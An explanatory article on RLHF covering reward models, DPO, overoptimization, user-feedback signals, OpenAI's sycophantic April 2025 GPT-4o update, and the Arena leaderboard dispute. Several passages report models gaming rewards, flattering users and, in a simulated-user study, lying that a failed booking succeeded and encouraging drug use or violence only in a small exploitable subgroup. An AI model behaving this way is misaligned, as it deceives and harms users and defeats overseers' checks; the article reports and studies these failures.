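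Skywork's approach gave the best results in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 76.9 across the six test scores. Nvidia's older Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, nearly nine times its size, scored 76.7 and averaged 67.8. An earlier 8-billion-weight model from Skywork scored 71.8 and averaged 64.8. Network size doesn't explain the lead. The new model differs from the older ones in the amount of data, the way Skywork selected it and the underlying language model, and the effects of these three changes can't be separated using these scores.

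Fang and colleagues used the same network throughout their experiments. With soft labels, going from 8,000 MultiPref pairs to 20,000 HelpSteer3 pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 79.4%. Keeping the 8,000 pairs and switching to the model with quality labels raised it to 80.4%. But on PPE, the larger dataset raised the score by 1.6 points, while the quality labels lowered it by 1.1. More information about each output can sometimes replace more comparisons, but whether it does depends on what the reward model has to judge.

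Wang and colleagues note that raters of HelpSteer3-Preference still disagreed substantially after careful filtering, even though they used the same rubric. For a narrow task such as the leasing assistant's, a developer could start from an existing reward model trained on millions of general comparisons and spend the budget for human raters on the cases that matter most for that task, such as relative dates.

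## Optimizing a model against the reward, round by round

Once a reward model can score any output, the developer can train the policy to write outputs that score higher. Pushing the score as high as possible is risky, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs and can be badly wrong about others. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

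Here x is an input, y is an output that the policy π writes, and r is the reward model's score. π₀ is the starting model, usually one that has already learned from demonstrations. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Both averages are over the policy's outputs. If the policy is four times as likely as the starting model to write a reply, that reply contributes log 4, or 1.39, to the divergence. The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence from the starting model is penalized, so at β = 0.1 the reply loses 0.14 from its score.

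Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model's scores are valid, and to keep the outputs varied. In their story-writing tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, so raters only had to judge the style.

### What the penalty does

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

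π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the leasing customer the correct date in 20% of replies, and the reward model scores those replies 1 and all others 0.

| β | Replies with the correct date | KL divergence |
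|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 1.61 |

The same formula magnifies raters' mistakes. When 60% of raters choose the warmer reply with the wrong date, that reply scores 0.41 higher than the correct one, and the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the correct date in only 0.4% of replies.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the scores, so values from different projects are not comparable. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit summaries and 0.1 for news. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat model, gives 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

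### One update

Nobody can list every possible output and reweight it, so training approaches the solution in small steps. The policy generates outputs for a batch of inputs, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. It then compares each result with the expected score for that input. If three replies to the same message score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6, their average is 0.3. The update makes the first reply more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second roughly where it was. The cycle then repeats with new outputs. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

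Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations with 512 outputs in each, so the reward model scored about 100,000 to 200,000 outputs. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, so the full run took about 18 to 37 hours. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs per run and at most 60,000 human choices.

Developers often add to the basic objective. InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests during RLHF, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict ordinary text, as in its original training. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without those updates.

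Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the output scored below 0.15 on safety. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, 89% of the outputs below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe outputs scored below it. An unsafe output that scored above the threshold could therefore be rewarded for helpfulness, unless Meta had tagged the prompt.

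### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n outputs for an input, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the result from the original model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64, for n = 16 it is 1.84, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9. The method is simple and easy to undo, but generating each reply takes n times as much compute.

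Training a model on the best-scoring outputs avoids that continuing work. Meta had its largest model write several outputs per input, kept the best-scoring one, and trained the model to imitate it. Meta also trained the smaller models on these outputs. It used only this method for the first four versions of the chat model and added PPO for the fifth. At first, each version was trained only on the best outputs from the version before it, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best outputs from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures for the improvement.

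### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate, but it is the same for both outputs in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

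loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the reply with the correct date and halves that of the reply with the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

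In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did as well as PPO or better and took much less work to run. But the policy generates no new text during training, so if it drifts toward a fault that appears in none of the stored pairs, the loss will not correct it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimization means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the human raters. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. That model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights,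 were trained on 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold reward.

The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to 0 at the start, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

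reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b how quickly they decay. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when n is about 1,400. At n = 60,000 the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the reward model gives the chosen outputs higher scores than it did at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

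Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in real quality mainly to the policy moving beyond the outputs the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than people want. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of real quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall.

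Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same result as one, while a single pass over four times as many did substantially better.

At any given KL distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. KL distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

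Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

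### Newer evidence

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights learned from them. The researchers varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M). On this curve, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds about 87% as much as going from 600 to 6,000. Each further tenfold increase takes ten times as many new comparisons as the last and raises the peak by slightly less.

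Their theory also suggests how far to let a policy move. The useful KL divergence grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons supports only a fixed amount of extra divergence. A developer risks overoptimization by moving the policy further than this and wastes data by stopping short.

The experiments clearly rule out gains in proportion to M or √M. The exact curve is less certain, because a plain log M fit about equally well for the smallest reward models. Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons for every input, so larger datasets also covered more inputs, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, and part of the gain may come from that variety. They used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing outputs without training a policy.

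Simulations of this kind leave out a second gap, between what raters choose and what is good for the user. When a policy learns to write outputs that mislead raters, the reward and the raters' approval can rise together while quality falls. Lambert also uses "overoptimization" more loosely, for cases where too much RLHF makes a model worse in ways the developer's measurements miss. One example is OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which told a user who felt like a "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

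### Why feedback comes in rounds

If the trouble starts when the policy produces outputs unlike those raters have judged, the natural remedy is to have raters judge the new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of human choices. In the offline version, raters saw only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they kept judging new outputs as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

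| Task | Online model preferred to offline model |
|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 65% |
| Stories with positive sentiment | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive stories | 52% |

Fresh human judgments helped with summaries but made no clear difference for style, perhaps because style is easier to learn from a few examples. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Training runs also varied a lot, and the researchers could not repeat them many times with human judges.

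Collecting feedback continuously was hard to manage. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the supplier identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches. Raters judge a batch of outputs, the developer trains a reward model and then a policy, and raters judge the new policy's outputs in the next batch.

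Gao and colleagues estimated what rounds should gain. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by:

b × d × log k

Five rounds would add 1.6 × b × d, and the next five would add only 0.7 × b × d. The estimate is untested, and it covers only the part of the problem caused by the policy moving into unfamiliar outputs. New rounds don't remove a bias that raters bring to every batch.

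### Llama 2's batches and a vendor's six weeks

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 every week. Raters wrote an input, chose between outputs from two variants of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before training each new version, it collected comparisons on outputs from the latest one, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Raters also compared the new version with the previous one, so each batch also let Meta check that the model hadn't become worse.

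At the end of the project, reward models were still improving with more data, but they were much more accurate on clear cases than on close ones. Meta's helpfulness model scored the rater's preferred output higher 81% of the time when the rater had called it significantly better, and 55% of the time when the difference was negligible.

A developer without its own raters has to fit these rounds into a supplier's schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrives weekly for six weeks. Before deliveries start, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the developer gets its training and testing software ready. In the first weeks, the developer reads the early batches to find where raters misunderstood the task or the instructions asked for the wrong thing, and corrects both. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones,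 because the early data has more quality problems. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

Suppliers assign raters weeks ahead, particularly for mathematics and programming, so a developer often can't postpone a batch until a better model is ready. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of the schedule without any real improvement and have to keep buying comparisons of outputs from models they don't trust. Data that doesn't fit the training software goes stale quickly, because the policy has changed by the time the developer can use it.

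### Fresh comparisons or borrowed ones

On-policy data consists of judgments on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert cites research in which this data worked better for RLHF than popular public datasets that mix outputs from many models, but he says the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

Meta's tests give some indirect evidence. The table shows how often three reward models picked the output that raters preferred in comparisons of Llama 2's outputs and in Anthropic's public comparisons.

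| Reward model | Llama 2's outputs | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 72.0% |

The two public reward models did little better than chance on Llama 2's outputs. But Meta's pairs were harder for all the models, since Meta's own reward model also did 9 points worse on them than on Anthropic's pairs. The public models did 14 points worse, and the extra 5 points are a rough indication of how much unfamiliar outputs reduced their accuracy. The public models were also built on smaller or older networks, which could explain part of their overall deficit.

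Borrowed data can still be useful as an addition. Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets while it waited for data from its own raters. It found no sign that the public data did harm and kept using it alongside its own. It thought the variety might make the reward models harder to exploit. For DPO on borrowed comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the starting model to imitate the preferred outputs, which brings it closer to the text that raters judged.

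InstructGPT shows that a first model can succeed without many rounds. Most of its comparisons used outputs from models trained only on demonstrations, and few used outputs from models trained with RLHF. A developer of the leasing assistant could begin with a public reward model, but should have people compare the trained assistant's own replies before training it further.

### Having people judge the trained model

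During development, Meta chose among candidate models by their reward scores, which were quick and cheap to get, and had people evaluate the major versions as confirmation. It also scored outputs with a second reward model, trained on public data, to check whether the policy had learned to exploit the first. If it had, the two scores should have diverged, but Meta saw no sign of this.

For the final evaluation, three raters judged each pair of outputs on about 4,000 inputs. Llama 2's largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. When GPT-4 judged outputs on a different set of inputs, the model's win rate was above 60%. The near tie in the human test applies to general conversation, because the inputs included no programming or reasoning tasks. Raters also judged only the last reply in each conversation. *Llama 2* acknowledges both limits.

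Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters whose choices trained it. The model can achieve a high win rate by pleasing those raters, even if their choices don't reflect what the developer wanted. In their study, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, but they also preferred the post's first three sentences to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45%. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the intended quality.

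Ouyang and colleagues addressed part of this problem with their second group of raters, who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, so the model had not just learned the tastes of about 40 people. But because both groups came from the same suppliers, the test could not reveal a bias they shared.

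Tests that don't ask for a preference can help with that. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, which could not have been learned from the win rates alone.

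### Human comparisons in current training

RLHF is now one of several training steps, some of which use rewards that a program can check. For a math problem, a program can mark a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions with a checkable constraint, such as the one in his goldfish poem. A model answers the request once with the constraint and once without it. The developer then stores both as answers to the constrained request and marks the first as preferred, so nobody has to judge either.

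Laboratories disclose little about how much they still rely on people. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human comparisons for the version that handles images. Raters chose between outputs from a pool of recent models that Meta updated weekly. They marked their preference on a seven-point scale and could correct mistakes in the output they preferred. Llama 2's rounds used the same idea, here applied with several models supplying the outputs.

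*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, quotes Meta's statement that "most of our training data is model-generated" for Llama 3. Human raters can still judge model-written outputs, so the statement doesn't show what share of the judgments came from people. For Llama 4, released in 2025, the survey found only a vague reference to using language models to help select good inputs and outputs. Lambert reports that people now also supply inputs for training and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

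A developer can combine the two kinds of reward. For example, a program can check the leasing assistant's dates against a calendar during training, while people choose which of two correct replies they would rather receive. The program needs as much care as the raters do, because a model can learn to pass weak tests with wrong code, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

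## Ratings from users of deployed products

Once the leasing assistant is running, its customers also give feedback on it. Some of this feedback is explicit, such as pressing thumbs up or picking one of two replies. The rest is implicit. The developer infers a judgment from behavior, such as a customer asking the same question again. The developer doesn't have to pay for this feedback, and it comes from people who are actually looking for an apartment. But they haven't read any rating instructions, and every signal they leave has more than one explanation.

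### What products record

| Signal | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The reply helped | The customer liked the tone or was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs down | Something went wrong | The customer disliked a correct answer, such as "no pets" |
| Choice between two replies | One suits this customer better | The customer clicked either one to get on with the conversation |
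| Regenerated reply | The first reply was poor | The customer was curious about another version |
| Edited reply | The edit shows where the fault was | The customer has personal tastes, or knew facts the model didn't have |
| Follow-up complaint | The reply missed the point | The customer is angry about the rent |
| Continued use | The assistant is useful | The customer has no alternative, or still has no answer after five messages |

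A signal can also reward the wrong behavior because of how the developer counts it. Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, ranks agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) partly by signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. So a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

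In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how heart reactions, thumbs up and thumbs down in Meta's AI chatbot related to whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These links are weak. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that 31.6% would. The researchers controlled for the amount of first-day use, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

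### Who rates

Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A developer relying only on hearts would learn little about how well the chatbot does arithmetic.

The people who rate may also be more or less satisfied than those who don't. Suppose 90% of the leasing assistant's 10,000 replies satisfy the customer. If satisfied customers rate 1% of replies and dissatisfied ones rate 4%, the developer sees 90 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, an approval rate of 69%. Suppose a new prompt then adds a friendly thank-you to the end of each reply, and satisfied customers rate 2% of replies instead of 1%. Approval rises to 82%, though no more customers are satisfied. Comparing the approval rates of two prompts removes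 the bias only if both prompts draw ratings from the same kinds of customers.

A developer can check for this by having paid raters read a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody rated. Asking a random sample of customers for a rating also helps, although some will ignore the request.

### Live A/B tests

In a live A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. For the leasing assistant, half the customers would get prompt A and half prompt B. Assigning by customer is better than assigning by message, because otherwise a customer could get both prompts in one conversation.

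Unlike a paid rater, who compares both replies using written instructions and has no stake in the outcome, a customer looking for an apartment sees one reply, judges it by a personal standard and has to live with the result. Live tests can therefore measure things that raters can only guess at, such as whether a flat tone discourages people from booking. But they don't check accuracy unless errors affect something the developer records. A customer who asks for Thursday 22 October may not notice that prompt A's friendly reply says Thursday 15 October, and may give it a thumbs up. The mistake comes to light ten days later, when the customer doesn't arrive at the leasing office because they plan to come the following week.

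For this reason, the developer should also compare how many customers attend a viewing. Attendance is also far more common than reactions, so detecting a change in it takes fewer customers. If 0.1% of replies get a thumbs up, the developer needs about 1.6 million replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.11%. If 60% of customers who ask for a viewing attend one, the developer needs about 1,000 such customers per version to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 66%.

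### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied partly on an A/B test when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included changes to memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers, as paid raters do.

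The checks before launch gave conflicting results. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test may well have measured users' reactions correctly, but it couldn't measure whether the answers they liked were good for them.

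The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would catch answers that users later regret,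 but it would still count users who keep returning for flattery as satisfied.

### Training on real users' reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear from its account how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Han and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment at Meta, changing only the weight given to users' heart reactions in training.

Meta first trained a reward model on a million replies from real conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of this data, about a hundred times their real share, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Meta counted every other reply as negative, even though many people must have liked a reply without reacting to it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score closely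 tracked the live rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

The researchers then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Each version answered at least a million messages in a live A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
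| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results show both getting worse. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the gain. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

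The goodbyes are a clear case of overoptimization. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The aggressive version learned to end conversations that weren't over, and kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

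The 9.7% gain is much less certain than the 28% gain. At a baseline of 0.1%, it is about 97 extra hearts per million messages, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 187. The researchers calculated the interval as if every message were independent, but they had assigned users rather than individual messages to groups, and some users probably gave many hearts. If these repeated hearts raised the variance by 17%, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

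### Learning which users to mislead

Average results can hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users because testing on real ones would have been costly and ethically difficult. They started from a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, received a thumbs up or down, and was trained on those ratings. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, needs only single outputs labeled good or bad, the form most user feedback takes.

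One of their four settings closely resembles the leasing assistant. A user asks the model to book something, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to punish the model for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a setting modeled on therapy, where users gave a thumbs up when the model supported what they already wanted to do, it learned to encourage drug use and violence.

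The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This kept the approval of the other 98%, which the model would have lost by treating everyone badly. It could distinguish the two groups because the conversations contained clues about each user's character. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can't adapt to that person in the same way.

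Adding existing safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

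The researchers designed the simulated users' behavior and call one of the settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what can happen if a few users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. Meta's live test doesn't answer this either, because it compared average rates and types of conversation, not how the model treated particular users.

### Public voting on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets the public compare models. A visitor types an input, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, a tie or "both bad". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, though one session produced 118 votes.

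The site scores each AI model by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%. The calculation reweights the votes because some models appear more often than others. Small differences in score mean little, so Arena also publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the site at the time, introduced a correction for style (LMSYS, 2024). *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how it works. Like the length correction for comparing two prompts, it adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, along with terms for headings, bold text and lists. It divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 2% for answers of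 500 and 520 tokens but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the correction in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can penalize answers that are longer because they are better.

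In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats, which introduced two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so Arena added a term to correct for each. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also corrects for how long the answers took to load.

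### The dispute over private testing

Companies advertise high positions on Arena, so they have a reason to train models to please its voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Providers could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

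Publishing only the best of several uncertain scores exaggerates a model's quality. To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, roughly ±21 points each, overlapped. Two scores this uncertain would differ by about 12 points on average, even for identical models. But the same uncertainty would make the best of 27 identical variants score about 22 points too high.

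The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

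New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant Arena's voters like most. Arena considers that second part a real improvement, because choosing this way helps companies find their best models. Whether the improvement is real depends on how well voters recognize quality. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has an interest in the question, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

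Singh and colleagues also argued that the large companies received too much of the data. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that the 8.9% figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training isn't fully open. Singh and colleagues counted those models separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about which models count as open.

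Access to Arena data could help a company train its models to rank higher on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model's win rate would rise as much with human voters.

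Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules that followed. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score, which the rules still don't require.

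## The cost of human ratings and the use of AI raters

Users rate a product's outputs for free, but a developer who needs careful answers to particular questions usually has to pay for them. The main cost is the raters' time:

cost of ratings = judgments × (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly rate

If a human rater earns $50 an hour and takes 5 minutes per comparison, each comparison costs about $4.17. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 780 comparisons, which cost about $3,250. Collecting 100,000 comparisons to train a reward model costs about $417,000.

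Review, rejected work and the vendor's margin add to the cost of raters' time. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of judgments but the developer still pays for them, a second person paid at the same rate redoes one judgment in five as a check, and the vendor adds 30% to the total. The 780 usable comparisons then cost about $5,600 and the 100,000 about $722,000. These percentages are illustrative, but a budget that covers only raters' time is likely to be far too small.

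Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. With the overheads assumed above, that would buy about 69,000 comparisons. He thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on comparisons that never reach a final model. Vendors often discount the first batches and give priority to large or famous customers. Their standard terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

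### What raters earn

Pay depends heavily on the expertise a task requires. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the pay that workers reported. Other figures come from advertisements and recruiters. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* and PYMNTS report individual offers, while AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* takes medians from job boards between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, reports averages that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, compiled from salary websites.

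| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| US data workers, median | $15 | Communications Workers of America |
| AI trainers, average | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Generalists at Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| Mathematics and science, median for roles open to US residents | $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| All Mercor roles, average | $105 | CBS News |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
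| Psychiatry experts | up to $350 | CBS News |
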